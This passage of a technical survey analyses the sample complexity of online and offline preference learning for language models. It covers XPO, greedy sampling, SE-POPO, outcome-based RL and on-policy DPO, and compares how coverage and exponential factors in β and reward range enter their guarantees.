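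The link still has an interesting consequence for long runs. Huang and colleagues take all the data from an online algorithm with vanishing average regret, such as XPO, and apply a pessimistic offline method to it. The shortfall of the resulting policy is at most of order

e^(2R)·(1 + κ(e^(2R/β))·(average regret)/β)/√T,

leaving out logarithmic factors, including the size of the policy class. As the average regret goes to zero, the bracket approaches 1, and C_cov disappears from the leading term. The learner first has to reach that point, however. XPO's average regret is of order √(C_cov/T), so making the second term in the bracket less than 1 takes about C_cov·κ²/β² rounds, even without the other factors. For R = 1, this is about 86·C_cov at β = 1 and 2 × 10³⁷·C_cov at β = 0.05. Coverability no longer affects the eventual rate but still determines how long the learner takes to reach it.

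Huang and colleagues use both results in Transfer Policy Optimization (TPO), which is designed for settings where several imperfect reward models are already available. TPO runs an ordinary online algorithm in a fraction α of the rounds. In the rest, it samples from the candidate policy with the highest estimated value. The candidates are the optimal policies for the existing reward models and the policy that the pessimistic method extracts from TPO's own data. They call the use of this last policy self-transfer.

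With W existing models, TPO's regret is of order W·√T at first and eventually √T, with no dependence on C_cov. The eventual √T guarantee uses a fraction α = exp(−R/β) of exploratory rounds. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, this is one round in 485 million, so the guarantee applies only after far more rounds than any practical run would have.

The experiment used a version of TPO that replaces estimated values with win rates against the current policy, which are easier to measure. The task was to fine-tune an 80-million-parameter T5 model to summarize news articles, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. The sources were two automatic measures of similarity to reference summaries and two larger T5 models. After three iterations, TPO with DPO updates won 54.0% of comparisons against iterative DPO without transfer, 53.3% against a learner that used only the worst source, and 50.6% against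 one that used only the best source. By then TPO's own policy had overtaken the sources, and TPO had switched back to it. These modest gains show that transferring from other reward models can help, but the experiment did not measure coverage.

### Greedy sampling without a bonus

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes the bonus and keeps the logarithmic regret. The learner samples one response from its current policy and the other from π_ref, fits a reward function by maximum likelihood, and adopts the optimal regularized policy for that function. "Greedy" means that the learner uses its reward estimate without adding a bonus, though the policy is still random.

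This randomness replaces the bonus. The greedy learner in Foster and Rakhlin's counterexample fails because it stops choosing the better decision after one unlucky trial. A regularized learner never stops sampling a response, because with rewards between 0 and 1 its policy gives each response at least exp(−1/β) times its probability under π_ref. If two responses are equally likely under π_ref, the one with the lower estimated reward keeps a probability of at least 27% when β = 1, but its probability can fall to two in a billion when β = 0.05.

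The proof uses the same limits on density ratios to convert errors under any candidate policy into errors on the data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the regret is

Reg(T) ≤ O( exp(1/β)·d·log(|R|T/δ) ),

where d is the eluder factor for reward differences. Wu and colleagues obtain a regret bound of the same form for general preferences, where earlier guarantees were of order √T.

They also give an offline guarantee with explicit constants. If the data come from π_ref, so that their coverage coefficient is about 1, the greedy policy is within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ after

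(6/β)·exp(2/β + 1)·log(|R|/δ)/ε

comparisons. With two candidate reward functions, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this gives about 6,400 comparisons at β = 1 and 4 × 10²¹ at β = 0.05. The explicit factor of 1/β accounts for only a factor of 20 in the increase, and the exponential for the rest. In the two-response example at β = 0.05, about 22 million pairs from π_ref are enough, so the bound overstates the requirement enormously.

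In the simulations, which used six actions and β = 1, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimistic methods. At this β, exp(1/β) is only about 2.7, so the results support greedy sampling under strong regularization but do not test it at small β.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exponential with an explicit measure of diversity. Each response y has a vector φ(y) of d known features, and the probability that y beats y′ depends on φ(y)ᵀΘφ(y′) for an unknown matrix Θ. Θ changes sign when transposed, so swapping the responses reverses the preference. The model also allows cyclic preferences.

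Their learner plays the equilibrium policy for its current estimate of Θ, and draws the second response from a separate exploration policy. The constant C_min measures how well that policy covers the feature space, as the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φ(y)φ(y)ᵀ. Apart from constants, the regret is at most the smaller of

d⁴·(log T)²/(β·C_min) and d²·√T·log T/√C_min.

As β approaches zero, the second bound takes over, so the guarantee does not blow up.

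The fast rate holds for any strongly convex penalty, not only the KL divergence. Let X be the learner's shortfall, E the size of its estimation error, and D the distance between its policy and the best reply to it. A policy wins half of its comparisons against itself whatever Θ is, so errors matter only to the extent that the best reply differs from the learner's policy. This gives X ≤ D·E + E², up to constants. Strong convexity limits D to about √(X/β), and solving for X gives a shortfall of order E²/β + E².

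Coverage now depends on the exploration policy. In the two-response example, if A and B each have their own feature, 1/C_min is one million when π_ref is the exploration policy and 2 when the exploration policy splits evenly between A and B. The learner's own policy is greedy, but the second response explores, so its distribution has to be chosen well.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, uses a different measure, temperature-zero regret, which counts only the reward lost by choosing the response that the fitted reward function ranks first. Both responses in each pair come from the learner's current policy. If every candidate reward function scores one response above all others by at least a fixed margin, the total regret stays below a constant for any number of rounds. Once the data rule out every candidate with the wrong top response,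 errors in the policy's probabilities no longer add to this regret.

In Kang's simulations with six equally likely reference responses and β between 1/3 and 1, this regret leveled off within about 100 rounds. But for pairwise comparisons, the constant in the theorem contains exp(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute reward after centering on the reference average. Because of this factor, the bound can allow a very long initial delay even though it does not grow with T.

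### Where the exponential factors come from

The following values assume rewards between 0 and 1, with R = B = 1, and include only the factors that contain β:

| Guarantee | Factor | β = 1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-UCB | 1/β | 1 | 20 |
| Two-stage sampling, first stage | 1/β² | 1 | 400 |
| Two-stage sampling, second stage | 1/β | 1 | 20 |
| Greedy policy with a diverse second response | 1/β | 1 | 20 |
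| Greedy sampling, online | exp(1/β) | 2.7 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| Greedy sampling, offline | exp(2/β)/β | 7.4 | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Coverage from shortfall | κ(exp(2/β))/β | 9.3 | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Regret of the top-ranked response | exp(8/β) | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁶⁹ |

KL-UCB avoids the exponential factor by exploring. The bounds for two-stage sampling and the bilinear model avoid it by including separate coverage coefficients, D² and C_min. The other guarantees have no separate coefficient for how well π_ref covers good responses, and instead use the worst-case density ratio that β allows.

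For offline greedy learning, the quadratic formula shows how much this costs. Let C be the largest density ratio between π_ref and any policy π_s on the path from π*_β to π̂. The variance of e under π_s is at most its mean squared distance from any fixed number. Choosing the average of e under π_ref as that number gives Var_{π_s}(e) ≤ C·Var_{π_ref}(e), and therefore

J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂) ≤ (C/(4β))·E[(e(y) − e(y′))²],

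where y and y′ are independent responses from π_ref. In the two-response example at β = 0.05, C is 998,000, while exp(2/β) is 2 × 10¹⁷. The exponential is a crude upper limit on the concentrability of π_ref.

The logarithmic regret bound for greedy sampling is consistent with Xie and colleagues' lower bound, under which online DPO can fail for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds. The regret bound contains a factor of exp(1/β), so it is not informative until T is far larger than that number of rounds. At β = 0.05, the lower bound covers 6 rounds, while exp(1/β) is 485 million. The same lower-bound argument applies to the algorithm of Wu and colleagues if it breaks ties in favor of π_ref, because it draws both responses from π_ref, as online DPO does, for as long as its current policy is π_ref.

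A small change to the construction shows that the exponent 1/β is nearly tight for passive learners. Suppose A has reward 0, B has reward 1, and π_ref produces B with probability exp(−(1−c)/β) for some c between 0 and 1. Always producing B incurs a KL penalty of 1 − c, so the reference policy's regularized value is at least about c below the optimum. On average, it takes about ½·exp((1−c)/β) rounds before a pair sampled from π_ref contains both responses. When c is small, the exponent is almost 1/β.

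The two-response example is one of these problems, with c = 0.31 at β = 0.05. A passive learner accumulates an average regret of about 154,000 before it sees its first informative pair. With numerical rewards, KL-UCB's regret is within constant and logarithmic factors of (K/β)·log(β²T/K), which is about 285 for two responses and a million rounds.

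## Reward range and response length as multipliers of coverage

XPO's bound on the number of comparisons it needs is proportional to both coverability and e^(4·R_max), where R_max is the range of the rewards. In the two-response example R_max is 1, so this second factor is only 55, but it can easily be much larger. If people prefer one answer to another 99.9% of the time, as they might when a question has a single correct answer, the Bradley-Terry model places the two rewards 6.9 apart, and the factor is about a trillion. Longer responses can also inflate the bound, because XPO's coefficient measures coverage of whole responses instead of single steps.

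### What a nearly certain verdict reveals

Suppose the better of two responses wins with probability p. A single verdict then has variance p(1−p), and p changes at the rate p(1−p) as the reward gap changes. Estimating the gap with a standard error of s therefore takes about 1/(p(1−p)·s²) comparisons. For s = 0.1:

| True gap | Win probability | Win probability if the gap were 1 larger | Comparisons needed |
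|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73.1% | 400 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 510 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2,200 |
| 5 | 99.33% | 99.75% | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.9955% | 99.9983% | 2.2 million |

Once the reward gap between two responses is large, each further unit of gap multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 2.7. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that in the limit the better response always wins, so comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards.

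In 2024 Xie and colleagues called the exponential factor an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model and noted that every earlier offline or online guarantee had one. The table supports the weaker claim that a large reward gap takes many comparisons to measure precisely, but a learner looking for the best response doesn't need to know exactly how far it exceeds a terrible one.

Suppose π_ref always returns a response with reward 0, and the learner has found two better responses, with rewards 9 and 10. They beat the reference response 99.988% and 99.995% of the time. Identifying the better one with 99% confidence from these win rates takes about 150,000 comparisons of each with the reference response. If the two are compared directly, the better one wins 73.1% of the time, and 44 comparisons are enough. XPO never makes this direct comparison because it always draws its second response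 from π_ref.

The exp(1/β) in the guarantees for greedy sampling has a different cause. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret of greedy sampling is at most of order (1/β)·exp(2/β)·log T·log(|R|T/δ), where R is the class of reward functions. This bound removes the eluder factor of Wu and colleagues but still contains the exponential, which appears with numerical rewards as well as with comparisons.

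### Raising the standard of comparison

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) replaces the exponential factor with a polynomial one. Its algorithm, SE-POPO, runs a subroutine called POPO several times. In each run, the learner draws one response from its current policy π_t and the other from a fixed comparison policy π_sam. The first run uses π_ref as π_sam, and each later run uses the policy the previous run returned.

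POPO aims for a high win rate instead of a high reward. Its preference regret is

Reg_pref(T) = Σ_t [ P(π* beats π_sam) − P(π_t beats π_sam) ],

where π* maximizes the expected reward. The exploration bonus is the win rate against π_sam that a policy's own implied rewards predict. Optimism now concerns a probability, and the DPO loss already controls errors in that probability. XPO's proof has to convert errors in probabilities into errors in rewards, which is where its exponential factor arises, and POPO's proof skips that step. If the win probabilities are linear in d known features,

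Reg_pref(T) ≤ O( √(d·T·log(T/d)·log(|R|/δ)) + β·T·KL(π*‖π_ref) ).

The last term comes from the KL penalty and is negligible when β is small. For other classes, Chen and colleagues replace d with a version of the generalized eluder coefficient. Because π_sam stays fixed during a run, the potential argument for coverability also applies to this coefficient and limits it to the order of C_cov·log T. The bound therefore still depends on coverage, but without the exponential multiplier.

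A high win rate against a weak opponent doesn't guarantee a high reward. In the example with rewards of 9 and 10, the two win rates against the reference response differ by less than 0.0001. The central lemma identifies when win rates are a good guide. Let y* be the best response, y the learner's and y′ the opponent's. If y is better than y′ by at most 1, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20·R_max·[ P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′) ].

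This is because y wins at most 73.1% of the time. If y* wins at least 80% of the time, the bracket is at least 0.05, so the right-hand side is at least R_max, the largest possible gap. If y* wins less often, its reward is close to that of y′. Then either y wins noticeably less often than y*, or all three rewards are close together, where the Bradley-Terry curve is steep.

Now suppose π_sam falls 10 short of the best reward. The best response beats it almost every time, so a policy with little preference regret must also win almost every time. Responses that are better by only 1 don't win that often, so most of the learner's responses must have rewards more than 1 above the opponent's. The resulting policy becomes the next opponent. After about R_max runs, the opponent is within 1 of the best reward on nearly every prompt, and one more run produces a policy whose win rate reliably indicates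 its reward.

To count the comparisons, write ε_T for the average preference regret in a run. Each run adds a probability of order R_max·ε_T that a response misses the required improvement. Over R_max runs this grows to R_max²·ε_T, and each failure costs at most R_max, so the final shortfall is of order R_max³·ε_T. Since ε_T is about √(d·log(|R|/δ)/T), a shortfall of ε takes about d·R_max⁶·log(|R|/δ)/ε² comparisons per run, and in total about

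d·R_max⁷·log(|R|/δ)/ε²,

up to logarithms. This guarantee is for reward alone. It requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T, and the KL divergence of π* from π_ref to stay bounded.

A learner that can choose which responses to compare can therefore avoid the exponential factor. An offline learner can't choose, so if its data pair the responses with rewards 9 and 10 only with the reference response, it still needs about 150,000 comparisons of each. SE-POPO's analysis treats a whole response as one action, so the improvement applies directly to language models.

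### A small gain in experiments

The exact bonus requires fresh samples from the policy during optimization, which proved too slow, and reweighting old samples gave estimates that were too noisy. Chen and colleagues therefore simplified it to the average, over responses y′ from π_sam, of

σ( −β·log[π(y′)/π_ref(y′)] ).

This term provably differs from the predicted win rate by at most β/2 times a KL divergence, so the guarantee still holds when β is small. Like XPO's bonus, it favors policies that make the comparison responses less likely. But it cannot exceed 1, whereas XPO's logarithm keeps growing as a probability approaches zero.

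The main experiment trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three iterations, with a learned reward model as the judge. The first two rows below use the same judge for the evaluation, and the last two are public benchmarks with a different judge:

| Result after three iterations | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on held-out training prompts | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
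| Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| MT-Bench | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |

SE-POPO led every row, but it beat XPO by only 0.3 points on the held-out prompts and 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2. The researchers also used AlpacaEval results to choose the bonus weights for both exploratory methods. SE-POPO came first on four of nine academic benchmarks.

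These runs hardly test the effect of the changing opponent, because both responses came from the current policy, as in online DPO, and the bonus was zero in the third iteration. A separate test with iterative DPO isolates the choice of opponent better. When the second response came from the current policy, the win rate against the starting model was 87.0% after two iterations and 91.2% after three, compared with 86.8% and 89.4% when it came from the starting model. The gap after three iterations fits the theory that a weak opponent becomes less informative as the policy improves, though it is only 1.8 points.

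### Coverage of steps and of whole responses

For problems with several steps, the original coverability coefficient measures coverage of state-action pairs one step at a time. We write it as C_st to distinguish it from the trajectory-level version in XPO's bound.

Trajectory-level coverability can be much larger than C_st when many routes lead to the same state. If a robot on a grid of 100 squares chooses one of four directions 50 times, C_st is at most 400, but trajectory-level coverability can be as large as 4^50, or about 10^30. What the robot learns about a square on one route is useful on others, but trajectory-level coverability doesn't account for this.

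When a language model writes text, its state is the prompt and everything written so far, so different token sequences never lead to the same state. At the last token, C_st therefore measures coverage of whole responses, and no earlier token can have a higher coverability. To prove the second claim, let m(p) be the highest probability that any policy gives to a partial response p. A policy's probability of p is the sum of its probabilities for all extensions of p by one token, so m(p) is at most the sum of m over those extensions. Coverability at a given step is the sum of m(p) over all partial responses of that length, so it never decreases from one token to the next.

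Longer responses do not raise coverability by themselves. A class of two policies has a coverability of at most 2 at any length. But if the class contains every way of choosing between two tokens at each of 20 positions, coverability is about a million and doubles with each further position. Coverability is highest when the class has a policy for every possible response, where it equals the vocabulary size raised to the power of the response length.

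### Learning when only the outcome is visible

Xie and colleagues expected that algorithms based on the DPO loss would need trajectory-level coverability. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* showed in 2025 that a different kind of algorithm needs only state-action coverability, even if the learner sees only the total reward at the end of an episode.

The algorithm works with candidate value functions and candidate reward functions for individual steps. In each round, it chooses one of each together, to maximize

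λ·(promised value) − (Bellman loss) − (squared error in predicted totals),

where λ sets the strength of optimism. The Bellman loss measures how badly the value function fits the chosen rewards, much as in GOLF. The learner then runs H episodes, one for each step. In episode h, it follows the greedy policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest.

These mixed episodes make it possible to divide an error in the total among the steps. Let D_h be the error in the candidate's reward for step h. Let G_h(s) be the expected sum of errors from step h onward if the reference policy acts from state s, with G_1 and G_{H+1} set to zero. Then

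Σ_h D_h(s_h,a_h) = Σ_h [ D_h(s_h,a_h) + G_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) − G_h(s_h) ],

because all the added terms cancel. Each bracket involves only one step, and its mean square is small if the predicted totals are accurate in the episodes that switch policies just before and just after that step. The potential argument for coverability then applies to each step separately.

If total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the class of value functions is complete, the learner needs about

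C_st·H³·log N/ε²

episodes, where N is the size of the largest function class. GOLF, which sees a reward at every step, needs about H²·C_st·log N/ε², so the bound for outcome feedback is larger by a factor of H.

Choosing the two functions together is essential. Suppose the true reward is 0.20 at the first step, whatever the learner does, and at the second step it is 0.20 for action a and 0.19 for action b. A wrong candidate assigns 0 to the first step and, at the second, 0.38 to a and 0.39 to b. Both reward functions give a total of 0.39 for b, so a learner that fits the reward function first may settle on the wrong candidate, always choose b and lose 0.01 per episode. A joint choice favors the true rewards because their highest total is 0.40, so the learner tries a.

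This result does not reduce the number of comparisons needed for language models. In that setting, C_st equals trajectory-level coverability, and the bound has an extra factor of H³, which is a million for 100-token responses and has no counterpart in the XPO bound. The paper also gives a simpler algorithm for deterministic transitions, which include text generation. It needs neither a complete class nor separate reward functions, because differences in value between successive states already imply a total reward. Its bound contains H⁴. State-action coverage could reduce the feedback needed for an agent whose policy depends on a compact state, such as a board position, but not for one whose policy depends on the full transcript.

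The extension to preferences compares each mixed episode with an episode from the reference policy. It replaces the squared error with the Bradley-Terry loss and subtracts the reference policy's estimated reward from the promised value. The bound has the same form, but what *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* treats as a constant grows exponentially with the reward range. The table lists the factors that depend on the range, for a fixed accuracy in reward. It leaves out numerical constants and sets XPO's V_max equal to R_max:

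| Algorithm | Factor | R_max = 1 | R_max = 5 | R_max = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | R_max²·e^(4·R_max) | 55 | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Outcome-based, with preferences | e^(2·R_max) | 7.4 | 22,000 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| SE-POPO | R_max⁷ | 1 | 78,000 | 10⁷ |

XPO and the outcome-based algorithm both compare with a fixed reference policy, but their exponents differ, which suggests that part of XPO's factor comes from a loose proof. SE-POPO's polynomial is still large, and it exceeds e^(2·R_max) when R_max is between about 1.6 and 6.6.

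### When feedback on each step is worth exponentially more

Outcome feedback can be far weaker than per-step feedback if the learner relies on the structure of the rewards instead of coverage. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* proves this with a two-step problem. The learner picks a direction a from a known list of directions in d-dimensional space, one of which, v, is the best. The first reward is a term that increases with the similarity between a and v, plus a small bonus if a = v. The second reward exactly cancels the similarity term.

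A learner that sees both rewards can measure the similarity and work out v from about d²/ε² episodes. The similarity cancels in the total, which averages 2/3 for every wrong direction and 7/9 for v. A learner that sees only the total can therefore tell only whether it has found v. The list can contain 1.5^(d/2) directions, about 640 million for d = 100, and the learner may have to try a large share of them.

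Coverability reflects the difficulty because each direction has its own policy and C_st is the number of directions. Measures based on the structure of the step rewards, such as the Bellman-Eluder dimension, do not capture it. The same difficulty applies to comparisons of whole responses, which carry less information than the total rewards. If an annotator graded every step of a worked solution, a language model could in principle avoid the difficulty, but the coverability bounds would improve only by a factor of H.

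## How coverage improves during on-policy training

The coverage coefficients in the bounds so far stay fixed throughout training, but the coverage of a learner's own data changes because each update changes the policy that generates the next responses. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (January 2026), Kim, Yun, Lee and Jun track this change for a batched version of online DPO, which they call on-policy DPO. Their coverage improvement principle is that, with large enough batches, each update moves the policy into a region around π*_β where coverage is better, so the next batch is more informative. On-policy DPO has no exploration bonus, like the greedy sampling that Wu and colleagues analyzed.

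### Coverage measured in features

The policies in this analysis have the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩),

where φ(x,y) is a vector of d known features with length at most 1, and the weight vector θ has length at most R. The reference policy has θ = 0. The optimum π*_β has θ = θ*, which is the reward's weight vector divided by β, so a smaller β puts the optimum further from the start.

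For any direction u in feature space, let Var_π(u) be the variance of ⟨u, φ(x,y)⟩ over responses from π, averaged over prompts. The coverage of π*_β by π is the smallest C for which

Var_{π*_β}(u) ≤ C·Var_π(u) for every direction u.

Variance is the natural measure of coverage because comparisons reveal only differences, and the mean squared difference between two independent responses from π is twice the variance. If π's responses hardly vary in some direction, comparing them gives little information about that direction's weight.

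This coefficient never exceeds the largest density ratio between π*_β and π, and it can be much smaller. In the two-response example at β = 0.05, if A has a feature value of 0 and B has a value of 1, the variance is 0.000001 under π_ref and 0.00205 under π*_β. The coverage is therefore about 2,050, while the density ratio is 998,000. The coverage is smaller because π*_β generates B so consistently that pairs sampled from it would rarely contain both responses. This does not tighten the bounds below, because they also contain 1/λ, where λ is the smallest variance of π*_β in any direction. Here 1/λ is 487, and its product with the coverage is about one million.

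The local coverage C(r) is the worst coverage of π*_β by any policy whose weights lie within a distance r of θ*. The density ratio between two policies at that distance is at most exp(2r), so C(r) has the same bound. The bound falls from about 22,000 at r = 5 to 7.4 at r = 1 and 1.2 at r = 0.1. Below, C without an argument means C(R).

### What a fixed dataset cannot overcome

Kim and colleagues first proved a minimax (worst-case) lower bound for learners that have only n labeled pairs from π_ref. For any such learner, there is a problem on which the expected distance between the learned weights and θ* is at least of order √(C/n), ignoring factors that depend on the number of features. Reaching a distance of ε therefore takes at least about C/ε² comparisons.

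In one construction, the reference policy writes one common response 99.9% of the time and divides the remaining 0.1% equally among ten others. The target is nearly uniform over all eleven, so each rare response has a density ratio of about 900. The target also shifts each rare response's log-probability up or down by a small amount τ, and the learner has to find out which. Only about 0.2% of pairs contain a rare response, and even those carry information of order τ². Identifying the ten shifts therefore takes on the order of 10 × 1,000/τ² comparisons. The factor of 1,000 comes from waiting for rare responses, 1/τ² is the usual order of the number of comparisons needed to detect a small difference through noise, and the two multiply because the data source never improves.

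Here ε is a distance between weight vectors. The KL divergence between two policies is at most the square of that distance, so a bound stated for KL divergence grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². This agrees with the offline lower bound of Zhao and colleagues, in which coverage also multiplies the term that depends on accuracy.

### How one round improves the next

In each round, on-policy DPO draws n new pairs from its current policy π_k, collects preference labels for them, and minimizes the ordinary DPO loss on that batch alone. The loss is still measured relative to π_ref, and it is convex for these log-linear policies.

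Suppose the weights of π_k lie within r_k of θ*. The argument for the next round has four steps:

1. Because π_k lies in this region, it covers π*_β with a coefficient of at most C(r_k).
2. Fitting n comparisons reduces the mean squared error in predicted win probabilities, on pairs from π_k, to about d·log(n)/n.
3. Converting this into an error in reward differences costs a factor of e^(4βR), which arises in the same way as XPO's exponential factor.
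4. The coverage coefficient turns the error under π_k into an error under π*_β, and λ turns that into a distance between weights.

The new distance r_{k+1} satisfies

r_{k+1}² = a·C(r_k)/n, where a = 52·e^(4βR)·d·log(9βRn/δ)/(λβ²),

as long as r_{k+1} is at most R and at most 1/(2β). A smaller distance means better coverage in the next round, which makes the following distance smaller still.

The table follows this recursion for a coverage of 1,000 and a target distance of 0.01. It uses the limit C(r) = exp(2r), so a coverage of 1,000 requires R = 3.45, and it sets β = 1/R. Leaving out constants, logarithms, d and λ then reduces a to R².

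| Round | Comparisons | Distance before | Coverage at most | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 3.45 | 1,000 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 1.73 | 32 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 0.31 | 1.8 | 0.074 |
| 4 | 138,000 | 0.074 | 1.2 | 0.010 |

The first batch halves the distance, and the second, which is the same size, divides it by more than five. By the fourth round, coverage is almost perfect, and the batch is large only because preference judgments are noisy.

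The general theorem fixes a factor η below 1. If every batch exceeds a threshold of order C, the distance after K rounds is at most the larger of R·η^K and a term of order R/√n, ignoring logarithms and the factors above. The error therefore shrinks geometrically until it reaches a floor that does not depend on coverage. The theorem assumes that:

- verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly;
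- the features are known and fixed, and π*_β belongs to the policy class;
- π*_β has a variance of at least λ > 0 in every feature direction;
- √C(r) is a convex function of r, or the learner's designer replaces C(r) with a larger function that meets this condition, such as exp(2r);
- β·R stays below a constant, which means that rewards have a limited range. Otherwise the exponential factor remains in the bound.

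### Counting the comparisons

For C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the offline lower bound of C/ε² is 10,000,000 comparisons. The on-policy figure of C·ln(1/ε) is about 4,600.

That second figure counts only the cost of coverage. The full result gives a total of the larger of

R²/ε² and C·log(R/ε),

up to logarithmic factors. Since C is at most exp(2R), a coverage of 1,000 requires R to be at least 3.45, so the first term is at least about 119,000. In this case on-policy training saves a factor of about 84 instead of more than 2,000. Kim and colleagues call the gap an exponential separation, but this describes only the factor that multiplies coverage, which is 1/ε² offline and log(1/ε) on-policy. As in the two-stage algorithm of Zhao and colleagues, the cost of coverage is added to the cost of accuracy instead of multiplying it.

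Varying the batch size between rounds further reduces the total number of comparisons. The number needed in a round is proportional to C(r)/r², which is large at first because coverage is poor and large again at the end because the target distance is small. If C(r) grows somewhat faster than r², the learner can shrink its batches over about log R rounds and finish with one large batch. The total is then of the same order as the first and last batches combined.

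The first batch comes from π_ref, so the required batch size still depends on the initial coverage. In the two-response example, a batch of 4,000 pairs has a 99.2% chance of containing no comparison of A with B. If it contains none, the second round starts with no more information than the first, and coverage does not improve. The theorem is consistent with the failure of passive DPO at small β because the batches in that case are below the threshold.

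The explicit constants make the threshold very conservative. For this example, with R = 20 and δ = 0.01, the one-round formula requires about 380 billion pairs in the first batch, even when the actual coverage of 2,050 replaces the local worst case. About 22 million pairs would be enough to include the 44 comparisons of A with B that a learner needs.

### Choosing the comparisons in advance

A learner that knows the features can avoid the wait. Optimal experimental design chooses which measurements to take so that the resulting estimates are as precise as possible. A G-optimal design, as *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) explains, minimizes the largest variance of any prediction. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem of 1960 guarantees that for d features there is a distribution μ with

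max over y of φ(y)ᵀ·M⁻¹·φ(y) = d, where M = E_μ[φ(y)φ(y)ᵀ].

The left-hand side is the largest prediction variance, leaving out the factors for the noise level and the number of measurements. It depends on the number of features, not the number of responses. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) had already extended this theorem from single items to lists that people rank.

Kim and colleagues adapt G-optimal design to pairs of responses to the same prompt, which give no information about the average feature vector for that prompt. For each prompt, they find the response distribution that minimizes the largest variance after subtracting the average features. They then compute a second design over all prompts and responses, using these centered features, and keep only its distribution over prompts. Combining this prompt distribution with the response distributions from the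 first step gives their preferential G-optimal design, whose largest prediction variance is at most d². It is not known whether a better choice of prompts could reduce this to order d.

The sampler draws from an equal mixture of the current policy and the design, and it needs two rounds:

1. The design's share of the first batch limits the error on every response to every prompt. Once ε is below about 1/d, the density ratio between π*_β and the new policy is at most a constant.
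2. The new policy therefore covers π*_β well, so its share of the second batch brings the error under π*_β down to ε.

Each round needs about d·R²·log(1/δ)/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. This bound does not include C or λ, partly because the guarantee measures error by its variance under π*_β instead of by the distance between weights. Coverage still affects the bound indirectly, because R must be at least half the logarithm of C. The earlier exploratory method of Xiong and colleagues needs a number of rounds proportional to d and recomputes its exploration policy after each round.

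In the two-response example, the design splits evenly between A and B. The first mixture then produces B a quarter of the time, so 37.5% of pairs compare A with B. Getting 44 such comparisons therefore takes about 120 pairs instead of 22 million.

The designer does not need to know any rewards and can collect the design's share of the data before training. But the designer must know the features of every possible response and solve a separate design problem for every prompt. Standard methods find an approximate design in about d steps, but each step searches for the response with the largest variance, and there may be 10^500 responses. The features are also hard to fix in advance when training changes a network's internal representations. The sampler therefore needs fewer comparisons but more computation and prior knowledge. Kim and colleagues did not test it on a language model.

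### Learning from reward differences

If a reward model is available, the learner can train on its scores instead of preference labels. Reward distillation fits the reward difference implied by a policy to the difference between the two responses' scores. Because the scores have no noise, a candidate that is wrong on 1% of pairs can be ruled out after about 100 pairs on average. Kim and colleagues proved that the error of on-policy distillation is of order 1/n, compared with 1/√n for preference labels, until it reaches a floor set by the reward model's error. Their proof measures coverage with average absolute deviations instead of variances and requires the first batch to be larger than a similar threshold.

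REBEL, an existing distillation method, uses the previous policy in place of π_ref in each round, so repeated updates can move the policy past π*_β. Each exact update multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp(reward/β) before normalization, so K updates multiply them by exp(K·reward/β). Suppose two responses are equally likely at first, have rewards of 0 and 1, and β = 1. π*_β gives the better response a probability of 73.1%, but five REBEL updates raise this to 99.3%.

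One solution, preference distillation with fixed regularization (PDFR), keeps π_ref in the formula throughout and fits the win probabilities that the scores imply. Another, reward distillation with reward calibration (RDRC), keeps the previous policy but subtracts from each score the reward that the policy already reflects.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, recommend the kind of reset that REBEL performs. They aim for the highest reward, not π*_β, so they count concentrating on the best response as success. They also show that coverage can get worse during on-policy training. They measure it by the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of writing a best response. They constructed a one-prompt problem for REINFORCE, which takes gradient steps on expected reward, where this number is at most 6 initially. The number grows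 to order exp(c/√ε), for some constant c, before the policy comes within ε of the highest reward, even though expected reward rises throughout. This happens with exact gradients and with any strength of KL penalty towards the starting model.

This happens because a gradient step changes a response's weight in proportion to its current probability. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The first gradient step raises the second response's weight 2.2 times as much as the best response's, so its lead grows.

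This does not contradict the convergence theorem for on-policy DPO, which assumes that the learner fully minimizes a convex loss in every round. Huang and colleagues argue that online DPO with a fixed reference policy is prone to the same collapse, because its squared-loss version has the same solution as the KL-regularized objective. They don't prove this separately, and methods with the same solution can take different paths to it. For policies of the same linear form, they do prove that an on-policy version of REBEL preserves the starting model's coverage. The number of samples and gradient steps it needs grows in proportion to that coverage and like 1/ε³.

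### Experiments with language models

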